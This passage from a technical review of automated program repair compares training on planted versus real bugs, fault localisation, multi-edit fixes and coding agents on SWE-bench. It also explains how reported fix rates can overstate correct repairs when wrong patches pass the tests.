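where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Suppose the network gives 0.99 to the right answer for every correct function and only 0.1 for every bug. With cross-entropy, the correct functions add about 1,195 to the total loss and the bugs about 1,441. With focal loss, the correct functions add about 0.1 and the bugs about 1,168, so nearly all of the training pressure comes from the bugs. In practice, focal loss made little difference. For wrong variables, precision was 64.8% with it and 64.2% without it. Giving the network a separate output for whether a function is buggy mattered more,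 because precision was 49.5% when one output had to serve for both detecting and locating the bug.

The choice of training data had the largest effect. The table shows how well each version recognised buggy functions in the realistic test sets.

| Training data | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
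| Real bugs and mostly correct code only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both sets mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.5% |
| Two phases, with planted bugs in both | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Two phases, with real bugs in the second | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

The zeros in the second row mean that the network classified every function as correct. With only 626 real examples, it never learned to recognise a wrong variable. Mixing the two sets helped little because the planted bugs far outnumbered the real ones.

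The fourth row isolates the effect of the proportion, because the second phase used a realistic amount of correct code but still used planted bugs. Precision rose about tenfold for wrong variables, while recall fell to 6.3%. Using real bugs in that phase then raised both measures. So the correct code reduced false alarms, while the real bugs helped the network learn which bugs to report.

For wrong-variable bugs, two-phase training improved precision but made the detector miss many more real bugs. The detector trained only on planted bugs found 119 of the 336 real bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms. The two-phase detector found 46 and raised 25 false alarms. A programmer could read its 71 reports in a day, but it missed 290 bugs. It also repaired fewer bugs, finding the right place and choosing the right variable for 11.9% of the real bugs, compared with 21.7% for the detector trained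 only on planted ones.

A detector can become more precise by reporting only its most confident predictions, so the researchers also compared average precision, which summarises precision across every confidence threshold. For wrong variables and wrong operators, average precision was three to four times as high with two-phase training as with planted bugs only or with mixed data. Two-phase training had therefore made the detector better at distinguishing bugs from correct code, as well as making it report fewer bugs. For swapped arguments, a third type of bug, two-phase training gave a precision of 73.7% but a recall of only 5.7%, with no clear advantage in average precision.

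For wrong operators, recall fell only slightly, from 241 to 216 of the 491 real bugs, while false alarms fell from about 2,250 to about 200. Recall may have fallen so little partly because many of these bugs follow a few recognisable patterns. When the researchers ran the detector on the latest versions of 1,118 other projects and checked 100 of its operator warnings by hand, only 6 were bugs that made a program misbehave. Another 80 were breaches of Python convention, such as comparing a value with `None` using `==` instead of `is`. The detector had learned to report these because the training data included programmers' fixes for them. After the researchers filtered out such warnings, 37 of another 100 were bugs.

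Wrong-variable warnings were more useful. Of 100 that the researchers checked, 50 pointed to bugs and 10 to quality problems such as unused variables. One of the bugs was in an image-processing library, where a condition should have made two comparisons with `x_px` and two with `y_px`, but the last one used `x_px` again.

That result is better than the two-phase detector's test performance would suggest. The test set had one wrong-variable bug for every 183 correct functions, far more than the estimated one in 2,000 for real projects. At that lower rate, the detector's recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 14%. A likely explanation is that the estimate is too low because it is based on past fixes and leaves out bugs nobody has fixed yet. Some of the "false alarms" in the test set may also have been real bugs.

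Two-phase training also depends on a strong starting model. The researchers applied it to a graph network like BugLab's, which had no pretraining on ordinary code. After training on planted bugs and then real ones, the network found only 4 of the 336 wrong variables and raised 3 false alarms. Its precision was 57%, but that figure is based on only seven reports.

### Tuning on a program-writer's own mistakes

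Real bugs are easier to obtain when the faulty programs come from another model. Gupta, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize, Execute and Debug*, built a debugger for programs in Karel, a small teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. A separate network, the synthesiser, receives five pairs of grids and has to write a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. If the program fails on any pair, the debugger edits it, runs the new versions and continues from the most promising one, for up to 100 rounds.

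The researchers first tried training the debugger directly on the synthesiser's mistakes, but it hardly improved. The synthesiser failed on only 15% to 35% of the training tasks, so there were relatively few examples. Its failed programs were also usually quite different from the reference solution, even when a few edits would have produced another working program. Cross-entropy loss penalises such a repair because it differs from the reference.

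They therefore pretrained the debugger on correct programs with one to three mutations, such as deleting an action or removing a loop but keeping its body. These examples were plentiful, and each was only a few edits from the original program. They then fine-tuned the debugger on the synthesiser's failures. The table shows the share of 2,500 test tasks on which the final program failed at least one of six examples, one of which neither network had seen.

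| Synthesiser | No debugger | Debugger trained on mutations | Debugger also tuned on real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one program | 39.0% | 18.6% | 16.1% |
| Keeps 32 candidates | 22.0% | 14.9% | 14.3% |
| Runs partial programs as it writes | 12.6% | 10.7% | 10.2% |

Training on mutations alone gave most of the improvement. Tuning added another 0.5 to 2.5 points, with the largest gain for the synthesiser that wrote one program per task. In the last row, the debugger was tuned on a different synthesiser's failures, because collecting failures from the synthesiser in that row would have taken too much computation.

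The mutations worked better in Karel than in most of the Python experiments. Karel has very few commands, and the debugger could run each repair on the examples and discard the ones that failed. A bad repair therefore used up one of the debugger's 100 rounds, whereas a detector shows its wrong guesses to a programmer without testing them.

### Whether mutants can stand in for real faults

Software testers faced a similar question before repair researchers. Just, Jalali and four other researchers asked in the title of a 2014 paper whether mutants are "a valid substitute for real faults in software testing". Testers compare mutants with real faults by looking at which tests fail.

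*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes several ways to make it. One is to check whether the tests that expose a real bug also expose the mutants. Another is to count the share of mutants that are coupled to real bugs in this way. A third is the Ochiai coefficient, which measures how far two sets of failing tests overlap. If M is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and B is the set that fail on the real bug, it is

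|M ∩ B| / √(|M| × |B|)

If nine tests fail on the mutant, four fail on the bug and three fail on both, the coefficient is 3/√36, or 0.5.

A high score supports using mutants to judge a test suite, but it is much weaker evidence for using them to train a repair model, which also has to learn what to change. Suppose one version of `count_above` has `>=` instead of `>`, and another starts with `n = 1` instead of `n = 0`. Both fail a test with the list 3, 5, 7 and a limit of 5, returning 2 instead of 1, but the first needs a different operator and the second needs a different starting value.

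*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Khan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much real and artificial security flaws can differ. The study used artificial flaws that a language model had made by altering corrected Java code. It kept only the roughly 4% of candidates that failed the same tests as the original flaw, with identical error messages. By a tester's standards, these are excellent substitutes for the original flaws.

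They then asked 14 language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to repair each faulty function in one attempt. At least one model repaired 8 of the 15 real flaws, but only 10 of the 41 artificial ones. Each of the 14 models had a higher success rate on the real flaws. This reverses the usual pattern, though the sample is small and uneven. Seventeen of the artificial flaws were variants of two real ones, and no model repaired any of the 17. Without them, the result for artificial flaws would be 10 of 24, or 42%, not far below the 53% for real ones. The models may also have seen the real fixes during pretraining, since all the real flaws with known dates became public between 2013 and 2019.

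Researchers can also make synthetic bugs difficult on purpose. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces BugFarm. This tool finds the statements in a Java method that receive the least attention weight from a code model, then prompts GPT-3.5-turbo to plant bugs only in those statements. Changes there should barely affect the vectors with which the model represents the method, so the bugs should be hard to detect.

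The researchers ran FitRepair, a learned repair system, on 200 bugs from each of several generators, with up to 100 patches per bug. A patch counted as a repair if it passed the tests.

| Source of the bugs | Bugs that changed one statement | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| μBERT, which hides tokens and fills the gaps with a language model | 94% | 49% |
| LEAM, which learns from past fixes | 87% | 36% |
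| BugFarm, three versions | 46% to 63% | 28% to 29% |

FitRepair fixed between 28% and 49% of the synthetic bugs, depending on which generator made them. BugFarm's bugs were harder partly because more of them changed several statements, and partly because the other two generators mostly altered conditions, for which FitRepair has repair templates. Ibrahimzada and colleagues don't claim that BugFarm's bugs resemble real ones, so the low repair rate on them is no better an estimate of performance on real bugs than the higher rate on μBERT's.

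In their experiments, detectors trained on real bugs also did poorly on synthetic ones, classifying between 49% and 58% of methods correctly on test sets where guessing would get about 50%. Detectors trained on bugs from one synthetic generator and tested on bugs from another got 69% to 78%. The real bugs also came from different projects than the synthetic ones, which may account for some of the difference.

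*SWE-Synth* (2025) reports a survey in which 11 people with Python experience saw faulty code with its fix and error log, and judged whether the bug was real or generated. They were right in 55% of 377 answers, only slightly better than chance. But they judged bugs individually, and a training set made up entirely of believable bugs can still contain far too many of one type, or none of another.

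### Language models on planted and real bugs

For recent coding agents, planted bugs are no longer reliably easier to fix than real ones. Sonwane and colleagues ran three models in the same agent framework on several kinds of bug, including real bugs from SWE-bench Verified and bugs created by undoing commits that people wrote.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Reversed commits | SWE-smith bugs | Bugs an agent planted on purpose | Bugs an agent made by accident |
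|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 solved almost the same share of SWE-smith's bugs as they did of the real ones, while GPT-5 did 12 points better on SWE-smith's bugs. All three did worse on the accidental bugs than on the real ones. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of planting a bug, because the sets come from different projects and the accidental bugs involve much larger changes.

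Project size complicates many such comparisons. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) found that four language models were much worse at locating faults in *Defects4J* than in HumanEval-Java, a collection of short programs with planted bugs. The *Defects4J* bugs are real, but they are also in much larger programs.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing real and planted bugs in the same designs, which are modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Twelve language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each read a specification and one module and judged whether the module was correct. Forty-two designs had both a mutant and a faulty version that a code-writing model had produced while trying to meet the specification.

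The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). Both rates are low, but the models missed real bugs about three times as often. Mahmud suggests this is because a mutant changes one visible token, whereas a model's own mistake is part of code written to look right. The real bugs here were a model's mistakes, so the result may not carry over to bugs that people write.

Real bugs need careful checking too. Six modules counted as faulty in the original collection actually behaved correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. They accounted for half of all the missed bugs before Mahmud removed them, so keeping them would have made the models seem much worse at finding real bugs than they were.

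False alarms were a bigger problem than missed bugs. On the full set of 114 designs, the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. One of the two most accurate, Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking, missed 2.6% of the bugs and rejected 1.8% of the correct modules. Even at those rates, the reliability of its warnings depends on how common bugs are.

| Share of modules with a bug | True reports per 20,000 modules | False reports | Precision |
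|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9,740 | 180 | 98% |
| One in 10 | 1,948 | 324 | 86% |
| One in 2,000 | 10 | 360 | 3% |

The 1.8% comes from only two rejected modules, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a reviewer this accurate would be very useful for checking new code from a model that often makes mistakes, but nearly useless for scanning mature code, where bugs are rare.

Changing the prompt prevented some of the false alarms. With Mahmud's standard prompt, the models gave a verdict and then a reason. Asking them to trace the logic and give their reasons before the verdict raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules. Asking for the tracing after the verdict didn't help. Taking a majority vote over five answers from one model didn't help either, because the answers agreed in more than nine cases out of ten,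 including when they were wrong.

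## Where repairs fail: location, scope and missing information

A repair can fail at any of several steps. The system has to notice that the program is faulty, find the place to change, make the right change and get the result past a checker. If each step's success rate counts only the cases that got through the earlier steps, the fix rate is the product:

fix rate = P(noticed) × P(located | noticed) × P(right change | located) × P(accepted | right change)

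If a repair takes four steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the fix rate is about 41% (0.8⁴). This calculation leaves out wrong changes that the checker accepts, which can raise the reported rate.

Allamanis and colleagues reported that BugLab located 33.5% of its 2,374 real bugs and, when given the location, chose the right repair for 72.0% of the full set. If the two steps were independent, it would have done both for 0.335 × 0.720, or 24.1%, of the bugs. The measured figure was 26.4%. BugLab therefore repaired 79% of the bugs it located, and would have repaired about 69% of the others if given their locations. Bugs that are easier to locate also tend to be easier to repair, but the link is weak, so multiplying the two rates only slightly underestimates the combined rate.

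Better localisation would have helped BugLab more than better choice of repairs. With perfect localisation it would have fixed 72.0% of the bugs, compared with 33.5% if it had chosen the right repair at every location it correctly found. The gap was widest for wrong Boolean operators, such as `and` in place of `or`. BugLab located only 27.6% of these bugs, but when given the location it chose the right replacement for 96.9%, because these operators have so few alternatives.

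Detecting whether a function had a bug at all was also a weak point. When Allamanis and colleagues ran the same detector on the functions after programmers had fixed them, it classified only 32.6% as bug-free. Detection matters less in most repair evaluations, which begin with a failing test or a problem report.

### Finding the place to change

Many repair tools built before coding agents look for statements that may be faulty by comparing which statements failing and passing tests run. They often score each statement with the Ochiai coefficient, which measures the overlap between the set of failing tests and the set of tests that run the statement. Testers also use this coefficient to compare mutants with real bugs.

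Suppose `count_above` has `>=` where it should have `>`, and four tests all use a limit of 5.

| Values in the test | Result | Runs the `if` line | Runs `n += 1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7 | Fails | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 7 | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 2 | Passes | Yes | No |
| None | Passes | No | No |

The one failing test is among the two that run `n += 1`, so that line scores 1/√(1 × 2), or 0.71. The faulty `if` line scores 1/√3, or 0.58, and the remaining lines, which every test runs, score 0.5. A tool that follows this ranking starts with `n += 1`, which is correct.

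Rankings for real programs are often much worse. *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (2018) tested the most common setup on 395 bugs from *Defects4J*. A faulty line ranked first for 45 bugs, in the top ten for 140, and nowhere in the list for 132. A newer version of the localisation software reduced the number of unlisted bugs to 74, but ranked a faulty line first for only 38. Even these results count a bug that involves several lines as located if any one of those lines was found.

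*On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (2020) measured how many repairs tools lose when they aren't told where the bug is. The researchers ran 16 Java repair tools on the same 395 bugs, first with one shared ranking of suspicious statements and then with the locations the developers had changed. Each tool stopped at its first patch that passed the tests, and the researchers then judged whether that patch was correct. The table shows results for six of the tools.

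| Tool | Correct patches with estimated location | Correct patches with location given |
|---|---|---|
| TBar | 24 of 72 that passed | 54 of 85 that passed |
| kPAR | 10 of 63 | 33 of 63 |
| AVATAR | 19 of 57 | 30 of 50 |
| SimFix | 25 of 68 | 29 of 50 |
| ACS | 17 of 22 | 16 of 21 |
| jKali | 6 of 25 | 2 of 8 |

TBar, which applies repair templates collected from earlier tools, more than doubled its correct fixes when it was given the right location. Nearly two-thirds of its patches that passed the tests were correct, compared with a third when it used an estimated location. A tool working on the wrong line can find a change that happens to pass the tests, and then it stops searching. The right location also shortens the search. SimFix typically tried about 200 candidate patches before one passed when it used the estimated location, and about 20 when it was given the right one.

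Giving the tools the location of the developers' fix didn't help all of them, and jKali lost four correct fixes. One reason is that a bug can be correctly fixed in more than one place. ACS correctly repaired one bug by changing code that the developers had not changed. In `count_above`, changing the line without the bug to `n += v > limit` would also work, because Python counts a true comparison as 1.

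Learned systems lose a similar share of their repairs. SelfAPR correctly fixed 110 bugs with the location given and 67 without it, a loss of 39%. Ye and colleagues also list published results for RewardRepair, which fell from 87 to 51, and for Recoder, another learned system, which fell from 64 to 49 on the older part of *Defects4J*. The comparison is rough because the systems didn't all use the same localisation software.

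Coding agents don't depend on a ranking of likely fault locations. An agent can search the files, run the code and revise its guess about where the fault lies, so its SWE-bench score reflects how well it finds faults as well as how well it fixes them.

### Fixes that need several edits

Many real bugs need changes in more than one place. Programmers call each separate block of changed lines a hunk, and *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025) found that 372 of the 835 bugs in *Defects4J* (44.6%) need more than one. Researchers have often left such bugs out of their tests. *Multi²Fixer* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the well-known language-model systems ChatRepair and ThinkRepair were tested on only 483 of the 835 bugs, leaving out 352 harder ones.

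Even a fix in one place often needs new code. Half of Ding and colleagues' one-line fixes used a token found nowhere else in the file.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bug in Mockito, a Java library that creates stand-in objects for tests. A user wanted an object that had extra interfaces and could be serialised (saved as data), but the method that made an object serialisable overwrote the list of extra interfaces. The developers' fix needs two edits, in different classes, to work. One makes the method record the request in a flag, and the other reads the flag and adds the serialisation interface to the existing list.

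Single-site mutations don't teach this kind of repair, because every training pair shows a program that becomes correct after one edit. Planting several mutations in one program, as DeepFix did, usually doesn't make the fixes depend on each other. For example, a missing semicolon on line 3 needs the same repair whatever happens on line 12. In the Mockito bug, by contrast, the second edit uses a flag that the first edit creates. SelfAPR, whose training examples were each damaged in one place, fixed none of the 420 bugs that needed edits in several places.

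A repair that needs more edits has more chances to go wrong, and tests give little guidance along the way because a half-finished repair usually fails them, just as a wrong one does.

Multi²Fixer therefore splits the work among several language models. One, the coordinator, chooses which hunk to repair next. The others propose changes for it, and the coordinator picks one before moving on, so that later edits can build on earlier ones. Once every hunk has a change, the system compiles the program, runs the tests and revises the patch. The design relies on the assumption that choosing a correct patch is easier than writing one. GPT-3.5 failed to repair the Mockito bug in five rounds of self-correction, but when Hu and colleagues placed the developers' patch among the failed ones, the model picked it out.

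With GPT-3.5, the system fixed 326 of the 835 bugs (39%), including 27 that spanned several files. With the same division of labour but a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fixed 420 (50%).

There is less evidence on whether combined synthetic bugs help. SWE-smith's developers made thousands of them but left them out of their comparison of training data. BuggyMLE's small model learned to fully repair a few projects with ten bugs each. This shows progress at finding many faults, but not necessarily at making edits that depend on each other. The most direct evidence comes from SkillForge, a 2026 system that practises on synthetic bugs before it repairs real ones. After practising on bugs that altered one piece of code, it solved 63.2% of real tasks from two projects, barely more than the 62.3% it solved without practice. Results were best with five pieces altered together and slightly worse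 with seven.

Strong coding agents can already repair most bugs that need edits in several places. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested four agents on 404 such bugs in Java and Python. A repair counted if it passed every available test. Claude Code repaired 92.8% of the bugs and Qwen Code 27.0%. Accuracy fell as the edits became more varied and more widely scattered through the project.

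The researchers also checked whether each agent's patch compiled and touched every file in the developers' fix. Codex scored highest on this measure, at 75.3%, and Qwen Code lowest, at 40.4%. Since Claude Code can't have scored above 75.3%, it must have passed all the tests on at least 17.5% of the bugs, about 70, without editing every file the developers edited. Some of those patches may be correct repairs in a different place, and others may be incomplete in ways the tests don't detect. Both kinds count towards an agent's fix rate but not its measured localisation rate, so the fix rate can be higher.

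Difficulty locating bugs still limits weaker agents. When Nashid and colleagues gave Gemini-CLI a tool that retrieves relevant code from across the project, its repair accuracy rose by about 21%, which they attribute to better localisation. The agents also ran longer on failed repairs, using between 33% and 440% more input tokens than on successful ones, depending on the agent.

### When the code does not settle the right behaviour

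Sometimes a model can find the fault and write any change it likes, but still lacks the information to choose the right one. Take this function:

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

A two-line function that averages a list crashes when the list is empty. Returning 0 and returning `None` are both defensible fixes, and nothing in the code favours either. Returning 0 suits a sales report that has to print a number every day. Returning `None` shows that there is no average, which prevents a missing measurement from passing as a real zero.

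Lutellier, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *ENCORE*, noted that the same faulty line can need different fixes in different programs. Their networks read only the faulty line, so they couldn't tell such cases apart. The researchers instead trained several networks with different settings, collected their suggestions and used the compiler and tests to reject the bad ones. This fixed 47% more bugs than a single network did, but extra suggestions help only if there is a way to tell the right one from the wrong ones.

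A test that expects `average([])` to equal 0 specifies the correct result for an empty list. An issue is less precise, but it can explain why the fix is needed, for example because the sales report crashes on days when the shop is closed. That can guide decisions that no test covers. The rest of the code shows the project's conventions. If similar functions return `None` for missing data and their callers check for it, returning 0 could cause errors elsewhere.

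Coding agents can read all of this, which removes one of the main limitations of models that saw only a line or a function. When the requirement is incomplete or missing, an agent still has to guess what the programmer wanted, though a stronger model may guess correctly more often.

### Whether generated tests help an agent write the fix

An agent working on a SWE-bench task sees the issue but not the tests that decide whether its patch passes. Many agents therefore write their own test to reproduce the bug before they start on the fix. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) examined whether better reproduction tests lead to better patches.

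In one experiment, researchers ran mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, with GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The agent fixed 74 bugs using its own reproduction step, and 71, 71 and 73 when the researchers replaced that step with each of three specialised test generators. These differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the specialised tests helped.

Many of the tests were wrong. The three generators produced valid reproducing tests, which fail on the faulty program and pass after the correct fix, for only 50, 42 and 70 of the bugs. The other tests still failed after the correct fix, so an agent trying to satisfy them was working towards the wrong goal. Even on the bugs with valid tests, the agent fixed between one fewer and two more than before.

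A valid test can still miss part of a bug. In one issue, Django displayed Chinese characters in stored data as codes such as `\u4e2d`. The problem affected both the editable form and the read-only page, which use different files, but the generated test checked only the form. The agent repaired the form, saw the test pass and submitted its patch, leaving the read-only page broken. The agent was able to fix that page with an almost identical edit, but nothing prompted it to do so.

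SWE-Doctor changes both what the tests cover and how the agent uses them:

1. A language model splits the issue into separate requirements and writes a test for each, checking that the test fails for the intended reason.
2. A debugging agent runs each test, inspects the program's values as it executes, and records the likely fault, how the failure arose and a possible fix. The system rejects any diagnosis that isn't based on running the program.
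3. Mini-SWE-agent receives the requirements and diagnoses and writes the patch. Before submitting it, the agent has to check the patch against every requirement.

Guo and colleagues tested this with five language models on 436 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 107 from SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows averages across the models.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Cost per bug (Verified / Pro) |
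|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 73.7% | 50.5% | $0.23 / $0.52 |
| SWE-Doctor | 75.7% | 59.4% | $0.43 / $0.64 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the system gained two points but cost nearly twice as much. The larger gain on SWE-Bench Pro fits the idea that harder tasks have more requirements that a repair can miss, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

To see which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time on 50 SWE-Bench Pro bugs, using GPT-5.4-mini. The complete system fixed 28 bugs, and mini-SWE-agent alone fixed 22. Replacing the multiple tests with those of an existing generator reduced the total to 23 or 24, and removing the debugging step reduced it to 24.

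Guo and colleagues conclude that covering more requirements helps when the tests are valid, while debugging helps when they aren't. Their percentages imply that these two groups contain only 15 and 32 bugs, respectively. With valid tests, the system fixed 9 bugs with or without debugging and mini-SWE-agent fixed 8, so the first conclusion rests on a single bug. With invalid tests, the system fixed 17 bugs with debugging and 13 without, and mini-SWE-agent also fixed 13. The second conclusion is at least plausible, because watching a program run can reveal where a value goes wrong even if the test expects the wrong answer.

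SWE-Doctor's overall advantage held up better in repeated runs. Over five runs on 50 bugs, it fixed 54.0% on average, compared with 42.4% for mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Doctor fixed 20 of the bugs in every run and another 15 in some runs but not others.

### Learning a project before repairing it

An issue seldom explains the project's conventions, because its readers usually know them. SelfAPR learned some of these conventions from bugs planted in a project's older code. *SkillForge* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) applied a similar idea to coding agents without changing the language model's weights.

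SkillForge runs a project's tests and records which code each test runs. A language model selects several important pieces of code that work together, then rewrites them without seeing the originals, using only the surrounding lines and a description of what the test is for. If the rewritten code fails the tests, SkillForge turns the failure into a synthetic issue. The resulting bugs show where the model's usual way of writing code conflicts with the project's requirements.

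An agent then tries to fix these bugs, and the system turns its successes and failures into two kinds of notes. Some explain what a file does, where to start looking and which functions work together. Others list mistakes to avoid when editing a particular file. When given a real issue, the agent starts with the five most relevant explanatory notes and receives each file's warnings when it opens that file.

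For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers made 577 synthetic issues and let the agent use only notes from project versions older than the real fix. They compared the system with mini-SWE-agent running the same language models.

| Test and model | mini-SWE-agent | SkillForge |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 60.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.3% | 34.1% |
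| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5-mini | 47.6% | 51.7% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified, the average cost per real issue rose from 4.9 to 7.4 cents, including the cost of making and solving the synthetic issues.

One Django bug shows how the notes can help. When formatting 10⁻²⁰⁰ with two decimal places, Django printed `1.00e-200` instead of `0.00`. Without notes, GPT-5-mini found the right module but used the size of the exponent to decide when a number should count as zero. Its patch fixed the example in the issue but failed both tests that decided the result. With notes about how the project handles precision, it compared the number itself with the smallest value that two decimal places can show, and passed both tests.

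Reading the project alone did not produce the same gain. With notes that only summarised the relevant functions, written by a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 68.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and GPT-5-mini solved 54.4%, slightly fewer than with no notes. Practising on bugs made by rewriting one function at a time, as in SWE-smith, gave 68.0% and 56.4%. The researchers also chose the functions differently in that version, so the number of functions may not explain the whole gap.

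The notes were much less useful to a different model. GPT-5-mini solved 55.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2's notes, the same as without notes. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 65.2% with GPT-5-mini's notes, slightly fewer than without them. If the notes were mainly facts about the project, either model should have benefited. Chen and colleagues suggest that the notes mostly correct a particular model's habits, in which case a developer who switches to a new model would have to repeat the practice. The method also depends on the project's tests, so a model would learn little from it about code that the tests rarely run.

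## How to read a reported fix rate

Fix rates for different systems often measure different things. For DeepFix, a success is a program that compiles. For SelfAPR, it is a patch that passes tests and, in some cases, a manual comparison with the developer's fix. For a SWE-bench agent, it is a patch that passes tests hidden from the agent. A rate also depends on how many attempts the system had, what help it received and which bugs the researchers counted.

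### Six checks, from weak to strong

The weakest check is that the patched code parses, meaning that it follows the language's grammar. The next is that it compiles. The third is that it passes the tests available during the repair, and the fourth is that it passes further tests that played no part in making the patch. The fifth is that a person judges the patch correct, and the last is that the project's maintainers accept it into the code.

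A C version of `count_above` shows how a patch can pass one check and fail the next:

```c
int count_above(int values[], int size, int limit) {
    int n = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < size; i++)
        if (values[i] >= limit)   // should be >
            n++;
    return n;
}
```

The only known test uses the values 3, 5 and 7 with a limit of 5. It expects 1, and the faulty function returns 2. Here are five attempts to repair the condition:

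| New condition | Strongest check it passes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `values[i] > limt` | Parses | There is no variable called `limt` |
| `values[i] = limit` | Compiles | A single `=` overwrites every value with 5, which C treats as true, so the call returns 3 |
| `values[i] < limit` | Passes the known test | It counts the 3 instead of the 7, and would return 0 for the values 6 and 7 |
| `values[i] - limit > 0` | Passes further tests with ordinary numbers | The subtraction overflows if the value is 2,000,000,000 and the limit is −2,000,000,000 |
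| `!(values[i] <= limit)` | Correct for every input | A maintainer may ask for a plain `>` |

A person's judgement isn't final either, because a reviewer who wasn't thinking about overflow could easily approve the fourth patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 33 studies of how researchers decide whether a patch is right. In one of them, 35 professional developers rated 189 patches, with five judging each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 (62%).

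The software that runs the tests can also produce wrong results. An early set of experiments on PHP used the patched interpreter to help evaluate its own tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a project called UTBoost corrected the program that reads the test logs, and that alone changed the results of 79 patches.

### Exact match and the number of attempts

Exact match doesn't fit into this order because it counts a patch as correct only if it is identical to the developer's, so it rejects correct alternatives. For `count_above`, it would reject `limit < values[i]`. In one study covered by Wu and colleagues' audit, 45 of the 177 patches judged correct, about a quarter, differed from the developers' text, and exact match would have missed them. Some of these changed a different part of the program. But exact match needs no tests, so researchers can apply it to thousands of bugs from projects they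 can't run.

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2019) trained a network to turn faulty Java methods into fixed ones, using the same commits as for their bug-making model. It reproduced the developer's fix in 9% to 50% of cases, depending on how many candidates it could write for each bug. In the 50% figure, a bug counts as fixed if the developer's fix is anywhere in the list, so a programmer would still have to find it. Tufano and colleagues say that in practice the candidates would also need testing.

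If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If every attempt had an independent 9% chance of fixing any given bug, seven attempts would fix 48% of bugs. But bugs aren't equally hard. If a model always fixes 9% of the bugs and never fixes the rest, further attempts add nothing. Real results usually fall between these extremes. Drain and colleagues note that for short Java methods, allowing 20 candidates typically triples the success rate of the first candidate alone. *SampleFix* (2019) added beam search to DeepFix and found that it also did better with more candidates.

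When a test suite is used to select the patch, extra attempts also produce more wrong patches that pass. Suppose each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being correct and a 10% chance of being wrong but passing the tests, and the system stops at the first patch that passes. Going from one attempt to ten raises the chance of ending with a correct patch from 5% to about 27%, and the chance of ending with a wrong one from 10% to about 54%.

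| Attempts allowed | Bugs with a passing patch | Patch is correct | Patch is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 56% | 19% | 37% |
| 20 | 96% | 32% | 64% |

A paper that counted passing patches could report a 96% fix rate for a system that correctly fixes 32% of the bugs. In practice, the share of passing patches that are correct can be much smaller. For two older repair tools, SPR and Prophet, Fan Long and Martin Rinard found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the tools accepted an early passing patch, letting them search a wider range of changes led to fewer correct repairs.

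Revising a patch in response to test results has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models revised their patches for 449 Python tasks using tests that another system had generated. The models could not see the benchmark's own tests.

| Model | Passed generated tests before revision | Of these, failed hidden tests | Passed generated tests after revision | Of these, failed hidden tests |
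|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 | 251 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 | 198 | 71 |

Revision gave each model 22 more patches that passed the generated tests, but only 8 of Claude's and 9 of GPT-4o's also passed the hidden tests. Revision helped, but judging it by the generated tests would have overstated the improvement more than twofold.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Results on the 40 short programs in *QuixBugs* show the gap between passing and correct patches. Drain and colleagues cite a study of ten earlier repair tools, which together found a genuine fix for only seven of the programs. For another nine, every patch that passed the tests was wrong. Counting passing patches would have credited the tools with 16 repaired programs instead of seven. CoCoNuT, a neural system from 2020, found 13 genuine fixes and 7 false ones, so about a third of its apparent fixes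 were wrong. Drain and colleagues report that only 5% of DeepDebug's apparent fixes were wrong.

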